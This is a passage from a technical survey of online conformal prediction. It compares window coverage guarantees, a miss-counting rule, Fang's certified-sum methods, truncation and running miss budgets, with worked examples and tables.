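The method multiplies the wealth by share/alpha after a miss and by (1 − share)/(1 − alpha) after a covered round. A series of misses raises both the share and the wealth, so the threshold grows quickly.

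The coverage theorem for UP-OCP applies to the whole record, but the update rule also implies a window bound that the paper does not state. When the share is below alpha, the threshold is negative, so the set is empty and always misses. The running total of excess misses therefore never falls below −0.5, so the method cannot build up extra coverage early to offset many misses later. The excess in any window is at most the long-run bound at the window's end plus 0.5. The table compares this with the other methods at alpha = 0.1.

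| Method | Most excess misses in any window up to round 10,000, scores up to 1 | Same settings, but scores up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference, step size 0.05 | 21 | No useful limit |
| SF-OGD, set up for scores up to 1 | 118 | No useful limit |
| UP-OCP | 175 | 217 |

UP-OCP is attractive when the scale of the scores is unknown, but it outputs an empty set whenever its coverage so far is above the target. Its bound also grows like √T, up to a logarithm, so for any fixed window length, it eventually allows every prediction in the window to miss. In a test on ten years of American Express share prices with a 95% target, UP-OCP covered 93.2% of the days and never missed more than four times in a row, while an older betting method missed 15 in a row.

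For other algorithms, a bound on linearized regret over the whole run gives no guarantee for a particular window. But the inequality in the proof holds in each round, so a bound on every window would give coverage on every window, though the paper does not include this extension. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has such a bound, because its usual regret proof works with slopes and can start in any round. However, deriving coverage from regret gives a loose result for this method. At a step size of 0.05, it allows about 600 excess misses over 10,000 rounds, while adding up the updates allows only 21. The paper gives a separate, sharper proof for this method.

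### Gradient equilibrium

For the pinball loss, gradient equilibrium is the same property as long-run coverage, so by itself it guarantees nothing about coverage on a window. But with a single threshold and a constant step, the sum used to prove it can start in any round, which gives the coverage bound for any window.

This extension to windows works less well when a method adjusts several thresholds at once, as it might for overlapping groups of rounds. A single threshold that leaves its range always moves back, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with two or more adjustable terms, the slope may point sideways. Each sideways move increases the squared distance from the origin by the square of the move's length, so the distance can grow like √T. The sum can still start in any round, but the terms no longer have a fixed range, and the limit on a group's excess misses late in the record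 grows with T. Ramalingam and colleagues found in experiments on groups that the terms grew much more slowly than √T. They conjecture that this is generally true when each round is either in a group or not.

### Swap regret

Swap regret allows a different replacement for each threshold the method used, rather than one comparison threshold for the whole record. For example, the replacement could be 0.5 in every round where the method chose 0.4, and 0.95 in every round where it chose 0.9. Low swap regret therefore means low ordinary regret within each group of rounds that share a threshold. The thresholds must come from a finite grid, such as 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1.

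Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret is equivalent to threshold-calibrated coverage, in which the miss rate is close to alpha among the rounds that use any given threshold. Multivalid prediction uses the same property to rule out mixtures of full and empty sets.

The equivalence also requires the scores to be smooth, meaning that among the rounds with a given threshold, no short interval contains too many scores and no long interval contains too few. Without this condition, the example with a constant threshold of 0.5 − 1/T would refute the theorem. It uses only one threshold, so its swap regret equals its ordinary regret, which is below 1.

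For scores that are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, the bound on the coverage gap at a given threshold is roughly

grid spacing + √(2 × swap regret / number of rounds with that threshold).

This is about 19 percentage points for a spacing of 0.05, a swap regret of 10 and 1,000 rounds at the threshold. Conversely, a coverage gap of at most 5 points at every threshold implies a swap regret of at most about 25 over 10,000 rounds.

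Low swap regret over the whole run does not prevent banking over time. Suppose a method always uses a threshold of 0.5, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 for 9,000 rounds, then between 0.5 and 1 for the last 1,000. Exactly a tenth of all scores exceed 0.5, so 0.5 is the best threshold in hindsight. Swap regret is zero and coverage is perfectly calibrated, but the method misses 1,000 times in a row. The problem does show up in regret on windows, since the method's ordinary regret on those last 1,000 rounds is about 200.

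Ramalingam and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of rounds, and a window such as rounds 5,001 to 6,000 can serve as a group. Low swap regret within every window would therefore give calibrated coverage within every window, provided the scores are smooth for each combination of window and threshold. They do not work out this case, and it is demanding because each threshold gets few rounds. With 21 possible thresholds, a window of 1,000 rounds contains an average of about 48 rounds per threshold, so even a swap regret of 1 at each threshold would allow a coverage gap of about 25 percentage points.

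### Detecting drift and recalibrating

If the data are independent from round to round, a method can target the conditional miss rate without minimising regret. Liang and colleagues' DriftOCP does this by setting its threshold from a collection of past scores, as ordinary conformal prediction does. It also tests whether the score distribution has changed, and uses the results to update the collection. This works because a shift too small to detect has little effect on the miss rate. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate changes by at most the largest difference, over all values, between the old and new shares of scores below that value.

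They also use "regret" for the sum, over all rounds, of the expected distance between the conditional miss rate and alpha, so their regret compares miss rates instead of losses. They bound it under abrupt changes at unknown times and under gradual change with a limited total. In both cases, the bound for DriftOCP matches the lowest that any method can guarantee, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

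For a rough estimate of the error to expect, suppose a forecaster knew when the changes happened and recomputed the threshold each round from the scores since the latest change. At a 10% target, the average gap n rounds after a change is about 0.24/√n. If three changes divide 10,000 rounds into four equal parts, the gaps add up to about 96, or an average of about one percentage point per round. DriftOCP has to detect the changes itself, so its gaps should be somewhat larger.

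This guarantee carries over to windows more easily than the others. No round can reduce the sum, so the total within any window is at most the total for the whole run. If that total is 96, the average gap over any 1,000 rounds is at most 9.6 points. Liang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definition. The actual number of misses would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 over 1,000 rounds.

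The main restriction is that the data must be independent. Forecast errors that persist from one hour to the next violate this, as do data chosen by an adversary who reacts to earlier prediction sets. The basic version of DriftOCP also needs a score function trained on separate data. A second version trains the model during the run, and its guarantee requires a stable learning algorithm, one whose fitted model changes little when a single data point changes.

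## How to guarantee every window on arbitrary data by forcing coverage

Low regret limits the misses in a window only indirectly and with extra assumptions. A method can limit them directly by counting its recent misses and outputting the full set whenever one more miss would break the limit. This works on arbitrary data and with any predictor, but the method may have to output many full sets.

### The counting rule

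Suppose no window of k rounds may contain more than m misses. Before each round, the rule counts the misses in the last k − 1 rounds. It outputs the predictor's own set if there are fewer than m, and the full set if there are m.

To see that this is enough, suppose some window of k rounds contained m + 1 misses. The first m would all fall within the k − 1 rounds before the last miss, so the rule would have output the full set in that last miss's round, and the full set cannot miss.

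No method with the same guarantee can use the full set in fewer situations. If m misses lie within the last k − 1 rounds and the method outputs anything smaller than the full set, the next answer may fall outside it and exceed the limit.

Engineers of real-time control software use the same kind of limit, called an (m, K) constraint, under which at most m of any K consecutive runs of a task may miss their deadline. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool that takes such a constraint and looks for starting states from which the controlled system is certain to stay safe. A hard limit on a prediction method's misses allows the same kind of analysis, because a designer can test a system against the worst pattern of misses the limit permits.

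When the rule is used with adaptive conformal inference, the method should update its threshold on forced rounds according to whether its own set would have missed, which it can check using the score of the true answer. Take a target miss rate of 0.1, a step size of 0.05, windows of 100 rounds and an allowance of 10 misses, and suppose the threshold is at 0 when all scores jump to 1. Ten misses raise it to 0.45, and the rule then forces 90 full sets. If the method treats these as ordinary covered rounds, they lower the threshold back to 0, so ten more misses follow and the cycle repeats forever. With the recommended update, the threshold passes 1 after 13 forced rounds and is still near 1 when the forcing ends.

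Delayed outcomes are a bigger problem. To keep the guarantee, the rule must count every set whose outcome is still unknown as a miss, unless it was the full set. With an allowance of 10 misses and a delay of 24 rounds, at most 10 of any 24 consecutive sets can be smaller than the full set, even if the predictor never misses.

### What the rule costs with a perfectly calibrated predictor

If each of the predictor's own sets misses with probability 0.1, independently of the past, a window of 100 rounds contains 10 misses on average. This is exactly the allowance, so the misses will often use it up by chance.

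The share of forced rounds can be estimated with a formula from telephone engineering. An exchange has n lines, and a call that arrives when all of them are busy is lost. Here a miss plays the part of a call that occupies a line for 100 rounds, the allowance is the number of lines, and the rule forces a full set when all lines are busy. If a is the average number of lines that would be busy if no call were lost, Erlang's loss formula gives the share of lost calls:

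E(n, a) = (aⁿ/n!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!).

Virtamo, in *Loss system*, derives the formula and gives a quick way to compute it. Start from E(0, a) = 1 and apply

E(n, a) = a × E(n − 1, a) / (n + a × E(n − 1, a)).

With 10 lines and a load of 0.1 × 100 = 10, the result is 21.5%. So even a perfectly calibrated predictor has about a fifth of its sets replaced by full sets, which lowers its actual miss rate to about 8%.

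The simplest derivation assumes that calls have random lengths, whereas a miss always counts for exactly 100 rounds. This makes no difference, because, as Burman (1981) notes, the number of busy lines depends on the length of the calls only through its average. The formula does require calls to arrive at random moments in continuous time, while there can be at most one miss per round. An exact calculation for separate rounds gives slightly lower figures:

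| Predictor's own miss rate | Full sets, Erlang's formula | Full sets, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.5% | 20.4% |
| 8% | 12.2% | 11.2% |
| 6% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| 4.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

To force coverage in no more than 1% of rounds, the predictor must therefore target a miss rate of about 4.5%, less than half the limit. If forecast errors are normally distributed, this makes its intervals about 22% wider.

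Longer windows require less forcing, because chance fluctuations are smaller relative to the allowance. The next table assumes a predictor with a 10% miss rate. The last column uses Virtamo's figures for the number of lines that keep losses within 1%.

| Window | Full sets if the allowance is 10% of the window | Allowance that keeps full sets within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.5% | 18 misses |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 117 misses |
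| 10,000 | 2.5% | 1,029 misses |

Anyone who sets a limit on misses over 100 rounds can therefore choose wider sets, frequent full sets, or an allowance of 18 misses instead of 10. These figures assume independent misses. After a change in the data, when every informative set may miss, the rule can force 90 full sets in every 100 rounds until the predictor adapts.

### Error-quantified conformal inference

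Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, obtain a strict window guarantee without an explicit count. Adaptive conformal inference makes the same correction after a near miss and a gross one. Their method adds a term that depends on the distance d between the score and the threshold:

next threshold = threshold + step size × (miss − alpha + d × slope at d), where d = score − threshold.

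The slope is that of the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−c × d)), where c sets how sharply the curve rises. The extra term is positive after a miss and negative after a covered round. Its size first grows with the distance and then shrinks, so a single extreme score can't move the threshold far.

Under the first theorem, at most one of any N consecutive sets misses the true value, where N is 1/alpha rounded down. This is the strictest limit that still leaves room for informative sets. The theorem requires a very flat curve and a step size above 2 × N × B, where B is the highest possible score.

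With alpha at 0.1 and scores up to 1, the step size must exceed 20. A miss then raises the threshold by at least 18, and each covered round lowers it by about 2, so the threshold stays above 1 for the next nine rounds. Because no score can exceed 1, all nine sets are full.

The threshold then returns to roughly where it was before the miss. If the next set covers the answer, another drop of 2 takes the threshold below 0, and it is reset to 0 in the proof. When scores are always positive, the method soon repeats a ten-round cycle of nine full sets and one set that contains only the forecast and misses. The counting rule with a window of 10 and an allowance of 1 gives the same guarantee. With a perfectly calibrated predictor, it outputs full sets in only about 47% of rounds.

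The published proof also leaves out a factor equal to the step size when it bounds the total effect of the extra term, and the theorem is false as stated. One counterexample uses a step size of 20.1 and a c of 0.0037, which satisfy the printed conditions. The threshold starts at 0, and the first score is 0.001, which is a miss and raises the threshold to 18.09. The next eight scores are 0. The extra term makes the threshold fall faster, to about 0.50 in round 10, where a score of 1 causes the second miss in ten rounds. A stricter limit on the slope repairs the proof. The maximum slope must be below 1/(2N² × (B + (1 − alpha + λ) × step size)), where λ is the largest possible size of the extra term.

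The experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions. Wu and colleagues gave each end of the interval its own threshold with a target miss rate of 5%. For that rate, the theorem requires a step size above 40 × B, but they used 0.05 to 1 times the range of the last 100 scores. Under the theorem's assumptions, that range is at most B, so even the largest step was at least 40 times too small. The curve had a maximum slope of 0.25, while the theorem requires about 0.001 or less. The good results in these experiments are therefore not evidence for the strict window guarantee.

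On Amazon share prices with the weakest of three forecasting models, the method covered 90.1% of answers with an average width of 47.0, while the plain threshold update covered 89.6% with an average width of 55.2. But the extra term breaks the argument behind the usual coverage theorem, because the excess misses in a window now equal the threshold's movement divided by the step size, minus the sum of the extra terms. That sum can keep growing.

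At a 90% target, most rounds are covered, and each covered round lowers the threshold more than it otherwise would. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a c of 1 and a small step size, the upward and downward moves balance at a threshold of about 0.83, so the miss rate is about 17% instead of 10%. The size of this bias depends on the scale of the scores, which may be why experimental results differ. Wu and colleagues report coverage close to 90% on all their datasets. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) reports coverage of only 82% to 83% on Microsoft share prices, even at the step size with the best coverage, and frequent undercoverage elsewhere.

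### Why no method can control every single round

The counting rule limits the misses that occur. Fang instead aims to control the conditional miss rate. Ideally, with probability at least 1 − delta for some small delta, this rate would stay at or below alpha in every round. Fang proves that no method with bounded sets can achieve this when the data may shift in unknown ways.

1. Pick any round. Since the method's set in that round is bounded, there is some number K such that the set lies between −K and K with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as one likes.
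2. Now change the data from that round onwards. Draw the next answer from a normal distribution whose mean is so large that the answer falls between −K and K with probability at most ε.
3. The method has seen the same data as before the change, so it outputs the same set. With probability at least 1 − ε, the conditional miss rate is therefore at least 1 − ε.

If ε is smaller than both 1 − alpha and 1 − delta, this contradicts the guarantee. The argument applies to every round, however much data the method has seen, because nothing in the past reveals the shift.

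Assumptions about the shift can remove the obstacle. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds at all times after a shift by weighting each past loss by how much more probable its data point is under the new distribution than the old one. Fang objects that these weights are rarely known in practice and that estimating them invalidates the guarantee.

### Controlling an average instead

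A set that is certain to miss raises the average conditional miss rate over k rounds by at most 1/k, so the average stays at or below alpha after a surprise if it was far enough below alpha beforehand. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024), which mainly treats independent data from one distribution, had suggested that it might be possible to control the average under shifts. Fang sets two such targets. The running target requires the average since the first round to be at most alpha at all times, and the rolling target requires the same of the average over a recent window. Each must hold with probability at least 1 − delta.

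Both methods use Fang's bound on the sum of the conditional miss rates. The bound, which Fang calls the certified sum, is the number of misses plus a safety margin. It holds on arbitrary data because, however the data shift, the difference between the miss indicator (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise) and the conditional miss rate is zero on average, given the past.

For the running target, the method is adaptive conformal inference, except that it uses the certified sum instead of the number of misses and adds a fixed reserve. With alpha and delta both at 0.05 and the margin Fang found most efficient, it outputs only full sets for the first 309 rounds.

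For the rolling target, both ends of the window need a margin. The certified sum of a window is the smaller of these two numbers:

- the number of sets in the window that are not full;
- the number of misses in the window, plus the margin at its end, plus the margin at its start.

The first number is a valid bound because no conditional miss rate exceeds 1 and a full set has a rate of 0.

Before outputting a bounded set, the method checks that it can allow one more miss. It computes the certified sum for every window that will contain the current round, once as if the set misses and once as if it covers. Each result must be at most alpha times the window's shortest possible length. The method outputs the full set if any check fails or if its nominal level, which it adjusts as in adaptive conformal inference, is zero or below.

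Fang's Theorem 4.2 states that this method meets the rolling target on arbitrary data. The proof is similar to the one for the counting rule. When the method outputs the last bounded set in any window, the certified sum is within the allowance whatever the outcome. Any later sets in the window are full and don't change the certified sum, so it is still within the allowance when the window ends.

The theorem's second part involves no probability. On every record, the share of actual misses in each of these windows is at most alpha. For windows of one fixed length, the method therefore gives everything the counting rule gives, plus a guarantee about conditional miss rates.

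### Why fast-growing windows become cheaper and fixed ones do not

The theorem holds for any window rule, as long as the user fixes it in advance and the start of the window never moves backwards. Fang studies three rules: a fixed fraction of the record so far, a power of the elapsed time such as t^0.9, and a fixed number of rounds.

The choice matters because the margins grow roughly as the square root of the elapsed time, while the allowance grows only with the window's length. If the window grows fast enough, the margins take up a shrinking share of the allowance.

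Suppose alpha and delta are both 0.05 and the window covers the latter half of the record. After 10,000 rounds, the allowance is 250 misses. If the method has missed 220 times, half of them in the window, Fang's formulas give margins of about 78 at the end of the window and 60 at the start. Together with the 110 misses in the window, these margins use up almost the whole allowance, so the method has to keep its actual miss rate near 2.2% to meet a 5% target. After a million rounds and 45,000 misses, the two margins add up to about 1,550, only 6% of an allowance of 25,000.

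For a fixed window of 500 rounds, the allowance is 25. Each margin is at least 16.4 from the first bounded set onwards, so two margins together exceed the allowance. The method can then guarantee coverage only by limiting the number of bounded sets, treating each as a certain miss. It can output at most 25 bounded sets in 500 rounds, so at least 95% of its sets are full. A fixed window of 5,000 rounds reaches the same state after roughly 700 misses. A fixed window therefore gives an informative guarantee only over a limited monitoring period.

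Fang's simulations had two shifts. After round 4,000, the average forecast error moved by two standard deviations. After round 7,000, it returned to zero, but the errors became three times as variable and one of the influences on the outcome changed sign. The table shows the highest average conditional miss rate over the window in question, for the median series, followed by the results for the last 3,000 rounds.

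| Method | Window | Highest average conditional miss rate | Full sets | Median width of bounded sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | Last 500 rounds | 27.9% | 0% | 13.16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Last 500 rounds | 7.5% | 2% | 14.75 |
| Fang, running target | Whole record | 3.9% | 3% | 15.07 |
| Fang, rolling target | Latter half of the record | 2.5% | 7% | 16.64 |
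| Fang, rolling target | Last t^0.9 rounds | 2.1% | 10% | 17.25 |
| Fang, rolling target | Last 500 rounds | 0.1% | 96% | 18.70 |

Fang's methods kept their averages below 5% in all 500 simulated series. The growing windows produced many more full sets early on. With t^0.9, 52% of the sets in the first 4,000 rounds were full. On data without shifts, the two growing windows produced full sets in only 1% and 3% of the last 3,000 rounds, and their bounded sets were 14% and 19% wider than those of adaptive conformal inference.

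If limiting actual misses is enough, the counting rule requires far fewer full sets than Fang's method. With a limit of 25 misses in 500 rounds and a perfectly calibrated predictor with a 5% miss rate, the counting rule outputs full sets in about 14% of rounds by Erlang's formula, compared with 96% for Fang's method. Fang's method requires more because it also controls the conditional miss rate.

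### Saving allowance before a miss

Under the long-run theorem, a method may miss first and make up for it later, but none of the rules in this section allow that. They require a method to have room for a miss before it outputs a set that could miss, because the data may shift in that round.

The counting rule starts with its full allowance of misses, so its first ten sets may all miss. If they do, no further set may miss until an old miss leaves the window. Fang's methods start with no allowance and gain alpha per round, so at a 5% target they take 20 rounds to build up room for one miss, even without a safety margin.

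The counting rule still lets extra coverage offset later misses, but a window of fixed length limits how much, because unused misses don't carry over once their rounds leave the window. Even after a year of easy data, the rule permits at most 10 misses in the next 100 rounds.

Growing windows make the guarantee practical, but they remove this protection because the longest permitted run of misses grows with the window. If the window is the latter half of the record, Fang's target of 5% permits up to 250 misses in the last 5,000 rounds at round 10,000, and up to 25,000 in the last 500,000 at round one million. The target allows these misses to be consecutive, although the method's safety margins keep the possible number lower.

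A user can limit these failures by running the counting rule on top of Fang's method, with a short window and a small allowance. The additional full sets have a conditional miss rate of zero and do not increase any certified sum, so both guarantees hold.

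## How to weigh the cost of tight coverage accounts on stable data

Even perfectly calibrated sets miss in random clumps. If each set misses with probability 0.1, independently of the past, 250,000 rounds contain 25,000 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 150. A rule that keeps the count within 20 of its target therefore has to change sets that were already well calibrated. How many it must change depends on how tight the limit is and whether it applies only to the count since the first round or to the count in every window.

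### Limits on the running total

Gui and colleagues study methods that keep the following promise on arbitrary data, after every round T:

size of the excess misses since round one ≤ κ × T^(1 − β).

Equivalently, the gap between the average miss rate and alpha is at most κ × T^(−β). The exponent β lies between 0 and 1, and a larger β gives a tighter limit. At β = 1, the limit on the cumulative gap (T times the average gap) is constant, as in adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size. The multiplier κ must be at least 1/2, which ensures that the limit always allows either a miss or a covered round.

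The cost on independent draws from one distribution can be measured by comparing the method with an oracle that knows the distribution and has a conditional miss rate of exactly alpha in every round. The two disagree in a round when the true answer lies in only one of their prediction sets. If both apply thresholds to the same score, the expected number of disagreements is the sum over rounds of the distance between the method's conditional miss rate and alpha. Liang and colleagues call this sum regret.

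The lowest number of disagreements that any method can guarantee is of order

T^max(1/2, β).

Some of these disagreements arise because a method that doesn't know the distribution has to estimate the right threshold from past scores. This leads to order √T disagreements over T rounds, even with no limit on the excess misses. Ordinary conformal prediction, recomputed each round from all past scores, achieves this order. At a 10% target, its disagreements total about 0.48 × √T, or 240 over 250,000 rounds.

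The rest comes from enforcing the limit. In the proof, the oracle's running total of excess misses changes by about √n over n rounds. The method's running total must stay between its limits, so it can change by at most 2κ × T^(1 − β). If β is above 1/2, the record can be divided into blocks of about T^(2 − 2β) rounds, long enough for the oracle's total to change by about twice as much as the method's can. Each block then contains about T^(1 − β) disagreements between the method and the oracle. There are about T^(2β − 1) blocks, so the total number of disagreements is of order T^β, even for a method that knows the distribution.

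If β is below 1/2, the limit grows faster than the oracle's random fluctuations. The oracle then comes near the limit in only a bounded number of rounds, however long the record is, and enforcing the limit adds at most a constant to the cost.

### Truncation

Truncation achieves the lowest order. It outputs the full set when another miss would break the upper limit, and the empty set when another covered round would break the lower limit. In all other rounds, it outputs the set from a baseline method, here ordinary conformal prediction.

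The baseline continues to learn from every true answer, including those in forced rounds. Changing the baseline's outcome in one round changes the truncated method's outcome in at most two rounds, so one baseline error can't cause a long chain of others. The truncated method therefore disagrees with the oracle in at most twice as many rounds as the baseline does, plus the number of rounds in which truncation would change the oracle's outcome.

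Gui and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 250,000 rounds each, with alpha at 0.1 and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With κ at 0.5, the limits at the end of the record are as follows.

| β | Excess misses allowed after 250,000 rounds | The same limit in standard deviations of the oracle's total | Order of the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,003 | 20 | √T |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.7 | √T |
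| 0.7 | 21 | 0.14 | T^0.7 |

The simulations matched the theory. At β = 0.3, truncation changed almost no outcomes. The number of changed outcomes grew roughly like √T at β = 0.5 and T^0.7 at β = 0.7. Every run stayed within its limits throughout.

### Why adaptive conformal inference costs more

Adaptive conformal inference can meet the same coverage guarantee with steps proportional to 1/t^(1 − β), but its disagreements grow like T^((1 + β)/2), which is above the lowest possible order for every β strictly between 0 and 1. The extra disagreements arise because the method moves its threshold after every round, even when the running total is far from its limit. On stable data, the threshold fluctuates around the right value by an amount proportional to the square root of the step size, and these errors add up over the rounds.

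In the simulations, although both methods had κ = 2 and adaptive conformal inference started at the correct threshold, it accumulated more disagreements than the other method at all three values of β. We can roughly estimate the totals after 250,000 rounds from the variance of its threshold, but these estimates are not simulation results.

| β | Adaptive conformal inference | Truncated conformal prediction |
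|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 850 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 240 |
| 0.7 | 7,700 | at most 700 |

With a constant step size, the number of disagreements grows in proportion to T for both methods, but at different rates. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05 allows at most 21 excess misses in any window. On the simulated scores, its conditional miss rate would be off by about 3.7 percentage points in an average round, which adds up to roughly 9,000 disagreements. Truncation with a constant limit of 10.5 on the running total also allows at most 21 excess misses in any window, because the total can rise at most from −10.5 to 10.5. It would output full sets in about 2% of rounds and empty sets in about 0.2%, with at most about 1,600 disagreements.

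The difference arises because adaptive conformal inference controls its running total far more tightly than its guarantee requires. On these data, the total has a standard deviation of about one miss, while the guarantee allows 21.

This comparison favours truncation only while the data are stable. Suppose that all scores jump to a new, higher value after 10,000 ordinary rounds. A baseline that uses all past scores then takes more than 1,100 rounds to raise its threshold. After the excess reaches its limit, the truncated method outputs about nine full sets for every miss until the baseline's threshold rises. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05 would recover after at most 23 misses. A baseline that uses only recent scores would also recover sooner, but its threshold would be less accurate on stable data. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep sets informative under drift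 while enforcing such a limit.

### What follows for limits on every window

The theorem is about totals that start at round one. The paper does not discuss what the theorem implies for windows, but we can derive this with the same block argument.

If the excess misses in every window must stay within a fixed number A in either direction, the running total must too, because it covers a window that starts at round one. This is the constraint with β = 1, under which the shortfall relative to the oracle is proportional to T. So no method can guarantee a fixed cap on every window and also match the oracle ever more closely as T grows.

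The proportion of rounds in which a method must disagree with the oracle can still be small. Take a cap of A = 21 and blocks of 13,600 rounds. The oracle's excess over a block has a standard deviation of 35 and overshoots the cap by about 12 misses on average (counting blocks within the cap as zero), so any method with this guarantee must disagree with the oracle in at least 0.09% of rounds. Truncation at 10.5 meets the guarantee by changing the oracle's outcome in about 0.4% of rounds. For a 10% target, truncation needs full sets in roughly a 0.45/A share of rounds, which is 2% for a cap of 21 and 9% for a cap of 5.

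Letting the allowance grow with the square root of the window's length does not avoid the linear cost if the same allowance applies to every window, because short windows recur throughout the record. For windows that start at round one, this allowance is exactly the change point, β = 1/2, where the cost is of order √T. Now suppose that every window of w rounds may contain at most √w excess misses. Two misses in a row give 1.8 excess misses, and the allowance for two rounds is 1.41, so the method may never miss twice in a row. The oracle does so in 1% of pairs of consecutive rounds. If we divide the record into separate pairs, the method must disagree with the oracle at least once in each of those pairs, which is at least 0.5% of rounds. A larger multiple of √w lowers this share but never brings it to zero.

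An upper limit that almost never affects the oracle in any window must also grow slowly with the length of the record, T. For a window of w rounds, an allowance of √(1.5 × w × log T) excess misses is enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded variables, the oracle exceeds this limit in any given window with probability at most 1/T³. There are fewer than T² windows, so the chance that it exceeds the limit anywhere is below 1/T. The limit rarely affects the oracle because it is so loose. For windows of 1,000 rounds in a record of 250,000, it allows 137 excess misses, or a miss rate of almost 24%.

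Dropping the lower limit does not help much either. For totals since round one, Gui and colleagues prove that a tight limit on one side alone carries a penalty of only order √T. Each miss that the method prevents leaves the running total lower than the oracle's, which allows more misses later. This does not help when the limit applies to every window, because some windows start after the extra coverage. An upper limit of 21 on every window would therefore still require full sets in about 2% of rounds, but would no longer require empty ones.

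### Running budgets and the price in set size

Counting disagreements ignores how large the sets are. A forced full set counts as a disagreement only if the oracle would have missed, so at a 10% target miss rate, nine out of ten forced full sets are not counted. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* instead measures the extra set size that a running budget requires. This budget caps the misses at alpha times the number of rounds so far. When alpha is 0.1, it allows no misses in the first nine rounds, so those sets must be full.

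Such a rule makes sense when each miss uses some of a resource that arrives steadily. In the paper's example, an inspector predicts the possible faults of each part and has to correct every omission immediately. If the correction budget grows by one unit every ten parts, and the inspector can save units but not borrow them, an omission that comes too early can't be corrected.

The price is the total size of the sets minus the total for the best sets that miss at rate alpha. It depends on when one measures it:

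| What is measured over T rounds | Lowest possible order |
|---|---|
| Expected extra size at the end, if T is known in advance | log T |
| Largest expected extra size at any fixed round up to T | T^(1/3) |
| Largest extra size reached within each run, averaged over runs | √T |

The logarithm arises because independent misses at rate alpha stay within the budget throughout with a probability of order 1/√T. Guaranteeing that they do requires distorting the miss pattern by an amount that grows like the logarithm of the inverse of that probability. The method that achieves this order chooses each round's miss rate so that all patterns that stay within the budget throughout and use it up by the end are equally likely. It has to know T, and its price is higher at some earlier round than at the end, because any method whose final price is of order log T must have an expected price of at least order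 √(T/log T) at some earlier round.

To keep the added width small at any round fixed in advance, a method needs a reserve of unused misses. A reserve of size L adds about L to the total width of the sets. To keep the reserve between 0 and L, the method must also shift its miss rate away from alpha by about 1/L per round. Narrower sets in some rounds partly offset wider ones in others, so the net width added by a shift is proportional to the square of the shift, or about T/L² over T rounds. The sum L + T/L² is smallest when L is of order T^(1/3), and the total added width is then also of order T^(1/3). The √T in the last row reflects chance fluctuations, which someone who picks the worst round in hindsight will always find.

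These results fit the theorem about disagreements. Keeping the reserve within T^(1/3) corresponds to β = 2/3, for which the lowest possible number of disagreements is of order T^(2/3). Shifts of size 1/L in each of T rounds add up to the same order, while their squares add up to T^(1/3). The method's loss therefore looks much smaller when measured by total set size than by round-by-round accuracy. For a user who relies on each individual set, the number of disagreements is the better measure.

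All three orders assume that the smallest achievable set size is a curved function of the miss rate. If the answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the function is a straight line, and keeping a tight coverage account never increases the average set size. A policy of nine full sets followed by an empty one then has as small an average size as any other policy with the same miss rate, even though none of its sets is informative.

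In a simulation of 262,144 rounds with a 10% target, the ideal sets had a total length of about 230,000. Outputting a full set whenever another miss would break the budget added about 160 to that total. Barrier, the method that keeps a reserve, added at most 44 in expectation at any fixed round. These increases are small partly because the full set was only 14% longer than the ideal one.

The paper's test on California house prices is more informative, since full sets there were about three times as long as the usual ones. The test used 5,160 rounds in shuffled order. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the budget in every run, by up to 12 misses. Using full sets to prevent this made its intervals 2.9% longer with one forecasting model and 4.1% longer with another. Barrier's intervals were 1.5% and 2.2% longer than those of the unrestricted method.

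### A strict budget still permits banking

A running budget permits a long run of misses late in the record, and the permitted run grows with the clean stretch before it. Suppose a method with a 10% miss target covers 10,000 rounds in a row. It can then miss 1,111 times in a row, because 1,111 is still within a tenth of the 11,111 total rounds. In general, at this target, a clean stretch of n rounds permits about n/9 consecutive misses. According to the paper, the budget does not imply coverage over rolling windows, which would require a separate cap within each window.

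How long a method can fail while obeying the budget depends on how large its reserve can grow. A guard that only adds full sets to another predictor prevents no misses until the reserve is gone. Barrier keeps its reserve below 4 + ⌈T^(1/3)⌉ on any data. At round 10,000 that ceiling is 26. The excess misses in a window equal the fall in the reserve, so every window up to that round has fewer than 26 excess misses, and the longest possible run is 28 misses instead of 1,111. The paper doesn't state this window bound, but it follows from the ceiling. To keep its reserve down during a long easy period, however, Barrier has to miss on purpose by outputting empty sets.

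### Short intervals on arbitrary sequences

So far the benchmark has been the best possible performance on stable data. Srinivas instead uses the best fixed interval in hindsight as the benchmark on every sequence, and finds that staying close to its length can lead to extra misses.

An example with a 50% target shows why. In the first half of the record, the answers are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01. In the second half, they either spread out between 0 and 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.0001. The best fixed interval is at most 0.01 long if they spread out, and at most 0.0001 long if they shrink.

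A method with 50% coverage must cover at least a quarter of all rounds in one of the two halves, and its choices in the first half can't depend on what follows. If it covers that many in the first half, its average length is at least 0.0025, which is 25 times the benchmark if the answers then shrink. If it covers them in the second half instead, its average length is at least 0.25 if the answers spread out, again 25 times the benchmark. Replacing 0.01 and 0.0001 with smaller numbers can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

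The general theorem describes how many extra misses buy shorter intervals. Suppose answers lie between 0 and 1, the benchmark interval has a length of at least w, and no interval of the method is more than μ times as long as the benchmark. On some sequence, the method must then make at least on the order of

(log(1/w) / log μ) × alpha × T

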